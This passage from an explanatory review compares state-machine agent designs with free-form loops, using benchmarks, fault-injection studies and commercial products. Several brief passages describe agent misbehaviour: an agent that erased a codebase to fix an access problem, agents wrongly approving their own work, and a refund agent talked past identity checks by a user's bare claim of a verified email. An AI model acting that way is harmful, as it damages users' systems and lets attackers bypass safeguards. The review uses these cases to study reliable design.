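A second test used 200 tasks on the Linux command line. With GPT-3.5, StateFlow solved 36.0% and ReAct solved 32.5%, a difference of seven tasks. A simple loop that received its true score after every command, feedback no real user could supply, solved 49.5%. On the database questions the same loop solved 56.4%, less than StateFlow. Wu and colleagues attribute this to partial credit on the command-line tasks, which lets the model track its progress, whereas a database query usually scores zero or one. The command-line result suggests that informative feedback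 can help recovery more than a state machine does.

### Getting stuck inside a state

StateFlow's largest gain was on ALFWorld, the household game, where it completed 83.3% of tasks with GPT-3.5, compared with 55.5% for ReAct. It cost $2.60, and ReAct cost $6.60. StateFlow's state machine has states for planning, picking up the object, heating, cooling or cleaning it, and putting it down. If the model picks up the wrong object, an error state prompts it to put the object back and decide where to look next.

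Most of the remaining failures occurred within a state. Of 21 failed runs, 15 ended while the agent was still looking for the object. Sometimes the model went back and forth between two places, and no transition prevented this. Splitting several states in two, so that finding an object and taking it became separate steps, raised success to 88.8%.

Another comparison suggests that a small addition to a loop can also help. ALFChat is a version of ReAct written as a conversation between an assistant, which chooses the actions, and an executor, which carries them out and returns the results. It completed 58.2% of tasks. Adding a third agent, which supplies a general fact about the game whenever the same action occurs three times in a row, raised this to 67.7%, closing over a third of the gap to StateFlow's score.

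ReAct also trailed StateFlow when agents could retry the whole task. With Reflexion, the agent writes down lessons from a failed attempt before trying again. After up to six rounds, ReAct reached 74.6%, still below StateFlow's result on its first attempt. StateFlow with Reflexion reached 94.8%.

### How newer loops lose track of an investigation

More recent models still have trouble managing a long task in a loop. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that diagnose faults in cloud software from logs, alerts and performance data. The study's ReAct agent ran on Codex, with detailed instructions for the investigation.

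Claude Opus 4.5 and o4-mini each abandoned their stated plan in over half of cases. Jha and colleagues give three reasons: the agents didn't update a plan when new evidence made it obsolete, forgot earlier steps as the context grew, or decided too soon that they had found the cause. Not all of these cases are necessarily failures, since abandoning a bad plan can be sensible.

About 12% of the tool calls by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, repeated an earlier call. Repeating a call could help an agent reconsider the data, but the researchers found no productive examples. In most cases, the agent resent a failed call without correcting it.

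The evidence on early stopping is weaker. The paper attributes 6.2% of failures to premature termination, but the same breakdown includes failures of communication between agents, which a single loop can't have. The figures may therefore describe the general classification scheme that the researchers borrowed rather than these runs. GPT-5.1 may often have stopped too early, since it read 0.8 million input tokens per run and did very badly, while Gemini 3 Flash read 5.4 million and did well.

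Verification errors distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than repeated steps did. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent wrongly approved its own work in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Repeated steps were common in both groups.

Jha and colleagues built an alternative, EoG, in which code keeps a queue of software components to examine. For each one, the model receives only that component's data and messages about its neighbours, and labels the component as the origin of the fault, a symptom, healthy or unclear. If a component's label changes, the code puts its neighbours back in the queue.

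The revision step lets the agent correct an early mistake. In one example, a database runs out of memory and looks like the cause. Traffic data then shows that other services overloaded it, and the agent traces the load back, service by service, to a flash sale. Without the revision step, an engineer might restart the database and see it fail again.

The table shows recall, the percentage of true causes the agent identified, across 35 incidents. A cause counts as identified only if the agent found it in at least two of three runs.

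| Model | ReAct | ReAct with EoG's procedure as a prompt | EoG without revision | EoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4 | 2.9 | 82.9 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3 | 0.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6 | 0.0 | 77.1 | 88.6 |

Most of the gain came from having code manage the search, and revision added 6 to 12 points. EoG also gave each call a much narrower context, so the queue alone may not explain the difference. EoG used more input tokens than ReAct when run with GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2, but fewer with Gemini 3 Flash.

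In the middle column, the loop seems unable to follow a complicated procedure from a prompt. That would be strong evidence for enforcing the procedure in code, but the result for Gemini 3 Flash is suspicious. The prompted agent found the cause in at least one of three runs for 71.4% of incidents, but it never found the cause of the same incident in two or more runs. If the runs were independent and equally likely to succeed, the 71.4% figure would imply two or more successes in about 27% of incidents. Jha and colleagues blame the burden of managing the search and the reasoning at once, but a technical fault in some of the runs could also produce this pattern.

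### Experiments that inject failures

Several 2026 studies inject known faults to measure recovery. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) injects one fault at a chosen step and separately scores whether the agent notices, changes its plan, recovers or repeats itself. It measures recovery against the result the same model reaches without the fault, so a weak model doesn't lose points for tasks it could never do.

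Even a controlled fault can give misleading results. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though the agents had different information. One agent may have ignored later data that contradicted a false tool result, while the other may never have seen such data.

Advice about recovery doesn't reliably help. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected tool errors while agents created files and issues in GitLab, a system for managing code. In the main comparison of 1,944 planned runs, recovery advice changed the success rate by −8.3, 0.0 and +1.1 percentage points relative to a neutral reminder. The last two results were inconclusive because of missing data.

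A revised policy worked better in a later test, producing correct results in 161 of 192 planned runs, compared with 142 for neutral feedback. It helped GPT-4o mini, but the stronger Sol and Claude models already completed every task where recovery was possible. Designers using strong models may therefore gain little from writing recovery instructions for simple tool errors.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that asking a model to reflect on its mistakes was not enough to make recovery reliable either. It also cites an earlier benchmark in which Reflexion was less robust than plain ReAct when several kinds of stress occurred together.

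*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of control designs. Its controller classifies a failure and picks a matching response. It waits and retries after a timeout, repairs a malformed input, fetches new documents when the old ones are out of date, and consults another source when two disagree. A budget limits the number of attempts, and a checker examines the result.

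On 100 artificial tasks with seven kinds of injected fault, this controller succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for simple retries and 93.8% for replanning from scratch. With only one recovery attempt, the rates were 94.0%, 85.3% and 88.2%, respectively. Choosing the right response therefore matters more when the agent has few attempts. This is consistent with the earlier finding that identical retries work poorly.

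These results provide little evidence about loops, though, because the main benchmark simulated the ReAct agent instead of running a language model. The list of responses also covered all seven kinds of fault, so the benchmark never tested the controller on a fault its designers hadn't foreseen. A smaller test used a live model on 15 tasks, but it compared only the new controller, retries and replanning.

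### A checker outside the loop

An agent can choose its own steps in a free-form loop while code decides whether to accept its answer. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes this design because a plain ReAct agent has no separate component that can reject its output. A plain ReAct agent that can't make progress often continues until it reaches a limit.

VReAct adds rule-based checks to a ReAct agent. The checks reject an answer that is empty, reports a tool error or has the wrong type, such as a date in reply to a "who" question. Code enforces each rejection and allows a limited number of new attempts. If they all fail, the agent declines to answer and reports which check rejected the answer. This counts as a proper reported failure under the definition of error recovery used here.

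The pilot study used an old eight-billion-parameter Llama model on five MuSiQue questions that each need four steps. Plain ReAct answered none of the questions in ten runs. Five of those runs hit a cap of 12 steps, and the five without a cap kept calling the same tool until the model provider cut them off. The version with checks answered correctly in eight of ten runs and declined to answer in the other two.

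The second set of runs with checks repeated the first exactly, so the eight successes are really four questions counted twice. (The paper says the same of a version with a planner, which can't be right, because that version succeeded in one run out of ten.)

The checks may not have caused the improvement. VReAct also blocks repeated actions by returning the stored result with a warning. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this rule alone might have prevented the endless runs, just as a rule about repetition helped ALFChat. They plan to test the checks and the rule separately.

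Rule-based checks produced eight of the nine corrections in the pilot without extra model calls. But they can miss a chain of plausible mistakes. In one run with the planner, the agent needed to find an Italian navigator, but it retrieved the wrong person and used that name in the next search. Every intermediate answer passed the checks because it had the right format and appeared in a retrieved passage.

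This weakness may matter more with better models. In a few informal runs, larger models stopped getting stuck, but on harder questions they sometimes gave fluent answers based on a wrong intermediate result. These answers passed the rule-based checks, but a model-based checker rejected some.

### Repairing a step that passed its check

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses a state machine to build engineering simulations, a much longer task that can take over 1,000 model calls per run. The agent first writes a plan with an engineer and then works through it one step at a time.

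For each step, the agent writes a script in the Generation state and runs it on a temporary copy of the simulation. In Verification, it tests whether the script ran and whether the result makes physical sense, partly by looking at an image of the model. If the step fails, the agent moves to Refinement, records a diagnosis and tries again. Code saves the change only after the step passes, so a failed attempt doesn't damage earlier work.

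Two other states handle problems that another attempt may not fix. Ask Human lets the agent consult the engineer when it is unsure or has used up its attempts. Exception pauses the run if the agent itself fails, then resumes it from the same point. Within each state, the agent is an ordinary ReAct loop that has a fresh context and can look up earlier attempts in saved files.

The agent ran three times on each of six problems, and 16 of the 18 runs gave a result within 10% of the published value. It entered Refinement 134 times. In 117 of these cases, the step's own check had caught the fault. The other 17 were attempts to repair eight faults that had passed their checks and showed up only in later steps. The agent fixed seven of the eight.

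Checking each step on its own would have missed some of those late faults. In one failed run, two steps used different units, and the conflict appeared only when the agent extracted the results. The attempted repair damaged the model and ended the run. In the other failed run, the agent reported a stress with the wrong sign, and neither the checks nor the reviewer caught the error.

The record of repairs is evidence that a state machine can recover from late errors, but we can't tell how much the states contributed, because Lei and colleagues didn't compare MarkovSim with a plain loop or test it with any of its parts removed. The agent also had help from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which played the engineer and corrected the work in 27 of 134 reviews. Some runs might have failed without those corrections.

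### Errors the designer did not foresee

The usual argument for a state machine is that it responds to a foreseen error the same way every time, as when AMOR moves on to the next document. Critics usually object that it has no suitable transition for an unforeseen error, whereas a model in a free-form loop can improvise.

Bholani (2026), in *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents*, illustrates the objection with 19 scenarios. In one, an agent refunds a customer and must then send a confirmation. The fixed workflow has a fallback for each single failure, so it sends a text message if email is down. If both are down, it finishes without reporting an error, and the customer gets no confirmation. The workflow failed silently in three scenarios, all with several tools down at once. ReAct handled all 19 but needed 123 model calls.

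The tools were simulated and the model followed a script, so ReAct's perfect score shows what a loop can do if the model always reasons well, not how often a real model would reason well.

Bholani argues that a workflow would need a separate transition for every combination of failures. Eight tools that can each be up or down have 256 combinations. The objection is fair if the workflow must complete the task in every case, but reporting failures takes only one rule, which sends any failed step without a working fallback to a Failed state. The customer would still receive no message, but the company would know that the step had failed.

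A state machine can also leave the repair to the model. StateFlow's Error state accepts any error message from the database, including ones the designer did not anticipate, and the model then decides what to do. Bholani proposes a similar division of labor, in which code looks for the cheapest route through the tools that still work and calls the model only if there is none. This handled all 19 scenarios with nine model calls. *DART* (2026) likewise adds recovery as a separate layer on top of an agent with explicit states.

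Free-form loops can have prepared responses too. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a plugin for Google's agent framework retries a failed tool up to three times, and OpenAI's framework turns the error into a message for the model. A prompt can also include instructions on when to give up, though a model may ignore them. The prompt in *When Tools Fail* (2026) instructs the agent to stop and name the failed step if no tool or other approach can complete it.

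The flexibility of a free-form loop helps least when a tool returns a wrong result that looks normal, because the model can't work around an error it hasn't noticed. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* cites earlier work in which models tended to trust such results. A state machine without a suitable checker has the same problem. For these errors, the quality of the checker probably matters more than whether the model or the state machine chooses the next step.

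To test the objection fairly, experimenters would tell the state machine's designer about some kinds of fault and withhold others. They would then test both designs on all the faults, using the same model and tools. If the objection is right, the state machine's advantage should shrink or reverse on the withheld faults. None of the experiments here withheld faults in this way.

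## What deployed systems use

Most agents in commercial use seem to follow steps that people set in advance. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence, drawn from interviews with 20 teams and a survey of other practitioners between April and November 2025. Coding agents are the main exception, and their success is the best argument against fixed structure.

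### How the study found its agents

The researchers first interviewed teams at large technology companies in their own professional network, then sought out teams in other industries, at companies of other sizes and on other continents. Fourteen of the 20 agents were in production and six were pilots. For the survey, the researchers recruited people through agent-building events, an online course and social media. They received 306 valid responses, but only 86 described a system in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip any question.

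Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows, in which people define the sequence of tasks beforehand. One team let its agent explore freely, but only in a sandbox where mistakes couldn't reach real systems, and with strict automated checks on its work. The other three fit neither description.

"Structured" covers a wide range of designs. One agent in the study helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, but it completes each stage autonomously. On the scale set out earlier, this is close to a state machine with loops inside its states. The count of 16 therefore shows that most teams fix the main stages, but not how much they let the model decide within each one.

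The survey's best-known figure is that 68% of deployed agents run fewer than 10 steps before a person intervenes (the abstract gives "at most 10"). That is about 41 of the 60 people who answered this question, and almost half of the 60 reported fewer than five steps. Pan and colleagues treat this as evidence of fixed workflows, but a step count doesn't show who chose the steps. A free-form loop that answers after four searches would fall under 10, while AMOR, a state machine, averaged almost 20 steps on HotpotQA. The figure is better evidence that people check on agents often.

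### Why teams limit their agents

The teams said they chose workflows mainly to keep control and let experts oversee the work. Many were also adapting a business process that already had a set order. They limited the number of steps because hard problems produced more errors, the model's plans varied from run to run, and long runs took time. Customer-facing agents had the tightest limits, such as fixed sequences of actions, approved document collections and required human approval at critical points.

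Cost seems to have mattered less than the experiments in earlier sections suggest. Teams that used the most powerful models said running them cost very little compared with the pay of the doctors or engineers whose time the models saved. Speed was not usually critical either, since 15 of the 20 agents could work in the background.

Many of the limits have nothing to do with the order of steps. One agent investigates faults in live systems but can only read data and write reports for engineers. Another has the same access rights as the person using it. Designers could put these limits on a free-form loop just as easily.

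The interviews are good evidence of why teams chose their designs but weak evidence that they chose well. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and trials that compared versions on live users. Such trials could compare a workflow with a loop, but the study reports no such results.

### How Agent Script hides a tool until the checks pass

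Some companies now sell products that combine state machines with free-form loops. One is Salesforce, which makes software for sales and customer service and started with a loop. *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* (Mui) describes a test of an early refund agent in which a Salesforce engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email". The agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared the refund.

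Salesforce's newer agents, on general release since February 2026, use a language called Agent Script. A developer writes some instructions as code and others as prompts for the model. According to the company, a compiler turns the script into a graph, and a state machine runs it. The program calls the model at steps that have a prompt and runs the others as ordinary code. Mui's post *Agentforce's Agent Graph* also gives a reason for storing the agent's position explicitly. If a customer filling in a home builder's inquiry form asks about the weather in Austin, an agent that relies on the conversation alone can lose track of the form.

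Salesforce illustrates the design with a bank transfer:

1. The agent collects the two accounts and the amount, and code checks that all three are present and valid.
2. Code compares the amount with the transfer limit. If it is too high, the model explains the customer's options.
3. Code fetches the balance and checks that it covers the transfer.
4. If every check passes, code sets a variable called "validation_passed" to true. Only then does the transfer tool appear in the list of tools that the model receives.

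The model can't call the tool early, however persuasive the customer is. Code, not the model, fills in the accounts and amount for the transfer, using values it has already checked. This is the same idea as a "finish" action that rejects unchecked answers. The model still converses freely and picks among the tools it can see, so the designer gets a guarantee about one dangerous action without having to script everything else.

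The guarantee depends on details that a developer could easily miss. If a script lets the model set "validation_passed" itself, the check is no better than a prompt. Hiding a tool until a condition holds doesn't stop the model from calling it repeatedly afterwards, so the developer has to write code that hides it again. One setting, which lets the model show a tool's output directly to the customer, makes the program skip any code placed after the model's turn. A rule placed there would sometimes not run, even though it looks compulsory in the script.

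### State machines as tools, and loops as states

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells Step Functions, a service that runs state machines companies write to coordinate their software. The service predates language-model agents. Since late October 2026, developers have been able to give these state machines to an agent as tools, according to an AWS weekly roundup. The agent decides when to start a state machine and what input to give it, and Step Functions then runs the steps in their original order (Salivio, 2026, *AWS opens Step Functions to AI agents in Bedrock*).

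Suppose a company has a refund workflow that checks eligibility, asks a manager for approval and then pays. An agent could start the workflow with an order number, but it could not skip the approval. It could still give the wrong order number, start the workflow twice or never start it. The designer also has to restrict the agent's other tools, because an agent with another tool that issues payments could bypass the workflow.

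A separate connector from AWS does this through permissions. The model can start a state machine, but only the state machine can access the company's other AWS services. The developer chooses which state machines to expose by listing their names or a shared prefix. If both settings are left blank, every state machine passes this filter, which could give the agent far more access than the developer intended.

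A state machine can also contain a free-form loop. In June 2026, AWS (2026) added a step that runs an agent loop inside a Step Functions workflow, for tasks such as classifying a document.

| Arrangement | What code fixes | What the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Script | The checks, and when each restricted tool appears | Its replies, and the next action among the visible tools |
| State machine as a tool | Every transition inside the workflow | Whether and when to start it, and with what input |
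| Agent loop as one step | The steps before and after the loop | The actions inside the loop |

In the last arrangement, the workflow waits at most 15 minutes for the agent. According to AWS documentation, the agent keeps running after that until it reaches its own time limit, which can lead to unexpected costs. If the agent can change things, the effects could be worse, because the workflow might treat the step as failed and start a second agent while the first is still working. The designer can avoid this by giving the agent a shorter time limit than the workflow's.

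These pages are good evidence of what the companies built but poor evidence that the products are more reliable, since the companies are selling them and the pages don't compare their error rates with those of a loop.

### Coding agents moved from pipelines to loops

In 2024, a fixed pipeline was among the best ways to fix software bugs with a language model. Agentless, from researchers at the University of Illinois, has three stages:

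- **Finding the fault.** The model reads the bug report and a list of the project's files, and picks the suspicious ones. It then narrows these down to particular functions and lines.
- **Writing the fix.** The model writes many alternative patches (changes to the code) for those lines.
- **Choosing a patch.** A program runs the project's existing tests and a new test that tries to reproduce the bug. It then picks the most common patch among those that did best.

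In Agentless, the model never decides what to do next, and it doesn't try again after a failed test. With GPT-4o, Agentless fixed 32% of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, at an average cost of $0.70. That was the best result of any open-source system at the time. SWE-agent, a free-form loop, had fixed 18% with GPT-4 a few months earlier.

The advantage didn't last. When OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, it reported that the model scored 39% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs that people had checked for fairness, with Agentless and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools for repeatedly editing and debugging files. The 22-point gap is large for the same model on the same benchmark, though the freedom to iterate may not explain all of it, because OpenAI may have tuned its tools to the model.

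Later that year, the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, a loop of about 100 lines of Python whose only tool is the command line. The loop fixed about 65% of the Verified bugs with Claude Sonnet 4, and over 74% with the best models by the end of 2025. The team said that stronger models no longer needed many of the special tools it had built for SWE-agent.

With GPT-4o, an older model, the same simple loop fixed only about 22% of the Verified bugs, whereas OpenAI had measured 33% for Agentless with an earlier version of GPT-4o. So the fixed pipeline helped a weak model, and the loop did better once models improved. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because AI companies now train their models to work in loops, and newer models may have seen some of the public fixes in training. A benefit from training models to work in loops would fit the evidence from search, where trained loops also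 did much better than untrained ones.

Loops are now common in coding agents, including Codex and many of the open-source agents that Rombaut examined. Goldberg (2026) reports in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* that thousands of autonomous agents wrote all the code for a program that imitates AWS on a developer's own computer. Their autonomy does not imply free-form control, because a fixed workflow can also run without supervision.

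### Why code suits a loop

Coding agents get quick feedback. If a patch breaks something, the compiler or a test often reports it within minutes, and the error message helps the model decide what to try next. Pan and colleagues found that such quick feedback is rare outside coding. If an agent handles insurance, a mistake may become apparent only when a patient's approval is late or the company loses money. The team that let its agent explore freely was among the teams that could check their agents' work by compiling and testing it.

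Mistakes in code are also fairly easy to undo. Developers keep past versions of their files, so they can discard a bad change before anyone uses it. A loop can therefore try a change and reverse it if it fails, which it can't do with a refund or an email to a customer.

The order of work is also hard to predict. An agent may have to read one file to learn which other file matters, and a failed test may show that the first diagnosis was wrong. A fixed path has low coverage, in the sense used earlier, on such tasks. Agentless could not return from the third stage to the first, even if clear evidence showed that it had picked the wrong file.

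None of this makes a loop safe by itself. Tests miss faults, and an agent with access to live systems can take actions that can't be undone. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that erased a codebase to "fix" a problem with access rights. Many teams also surround the loop with fixed steps. The agent works freely on a copy of the code, but it can't skip the tests, or any human review, required before release.

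### Will better models make structure unnecessary?

The history of coding agents suggests a general argument for building a simple loop and waiting for better models. Designers add fixed steps to make up for a model's weaknesses, such as failing to check its work. As models improve, those weaknesses shrink, but the steps still prevent the model from taking a better approach. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton similarly argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the task.

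The argument is fairly convincing for structure that only tells the model how to do a task. But in the customer-support experiment, GPT-4o could do without the state machine only when nothing went wrong, so a model can stop needing structure in easy cases well before it stops needing it in hard ones.

Upgrading to a newer model can also break a working agent. Pan and colleagues found that prompts, tests and surrounding code often depend on the behavior of a particular model, and one team kept running old models beside new ones for this reason. This counts against elaborate structure, because an upgrade can break more of it, but it also counts against assuming that a better model automatically makes a better agent.

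Defenders of structure usually reply that some reasons for it have little to do with how capable the model is. The strongest case is permissions. A bank has to know in advance that no one can talk its agent into an unauthorised transfer, and hiding the transfer tool can establish this in a way that a model's good record can't. The agent may also read text from attackers, who will improve their methods as models improve. These reasons justify firm limits on a few actions, but not a fixed order for the whole task. A free-form loop that hides the transfer tool until the checks pass would meet the bank's requirement.

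Auditing is a somewhat weaker reason to use a fixed workflow. Salesforce argues that "the agent decided" is not an acceptable explanation in a compliance review, and that when an agent's steps vary between runs, its records vary too. But a free-form loop can keep a complete log, which an auditor can use to check whether a particular transaction followed the rules. A fixed workflow adds assurance about future transactions and makes it easier to compare many records.

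The cost argument for workflows depends on the volume of work. In the 19-task comparison, the workflow was cheaper on every task, which matters to a company that handles millions of routine requests. It matters much less to the teams that compared the price of a run with a doctor's time. Falling prices weaken the argument further, though a loop may also take more steps as each one gets cheaper. Mui describes saving money in a structured system by using small models of about 8 to 32 billion parameters to route requests and keeping larger ones for harder reasoning.

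Geambasu and colleagues go further and argue that even a very capable model shouldn't plan and carry out a risky task within seconds. People trust ordinary software because its makers design it, test it, attack it and release it gradually, and an improvising loop skips these steps. Their example is a request to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended by email. An agent that searches the inbox might find the wrong Bob, or a message from an attacker. A more careful design could show a booking button beside a recommendation, but only for trusted sites, and let the user click it. An attacker who fooled the model could at worst cause a misplaced button, though the model could still get the dates wrong.

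They propose that AI agents build and test such workflows once, and that many users then share them. Better models would make this cheaper, so progress in AI could lead to more fixed workflows rather than fewer. Kumar and colleagues have already shown that a strong model can write workflows for a weaker one to run. But the shared store has not been tested in experiments, and it would work only if many people's requests are similar enough to use the same workflow. Loose written instructions cover many more requests than a precise program does, but they guarantee little.

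### What popularity can show about reliability

If 16 of 20 teams use structured workflows, then such workflows are good enough for real use in a range of industries, but they don't necessarily fail less often than loops would on the same tasks. The study includes only agents that reached a pilot or production, so it doesn't count the workflows and loops that teams abandoned. If cautious managers approve workflows more readily than loops, workflows would be common among deployed agents even if both designs were equally reliable.

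The sample adds to the uncertainty. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, companies chose whether to take part, and the survey probably over-represents people in the researchers' networks. Pan and colleagues describe their results as qualitative evidence about how teams work, not fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The agents also ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, which are now far behind the best, so teams may have loosened their limits on agents since then.

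The popularity of loops in coding has the same problem. Coding agents can run tests and undo changes, which insurance agents usually can't, so the designs may differ because the tasks do, not because one design is generally better. A company that switched designs but kept the same tasks could provide better evidence. Salesforce switched from a loop to a graph, but it changed much else in the product at the same time. To learn about reliability from deployed systems, researchers would need failure counts from before and after such a switch, with the same model, tools and kinds of request.
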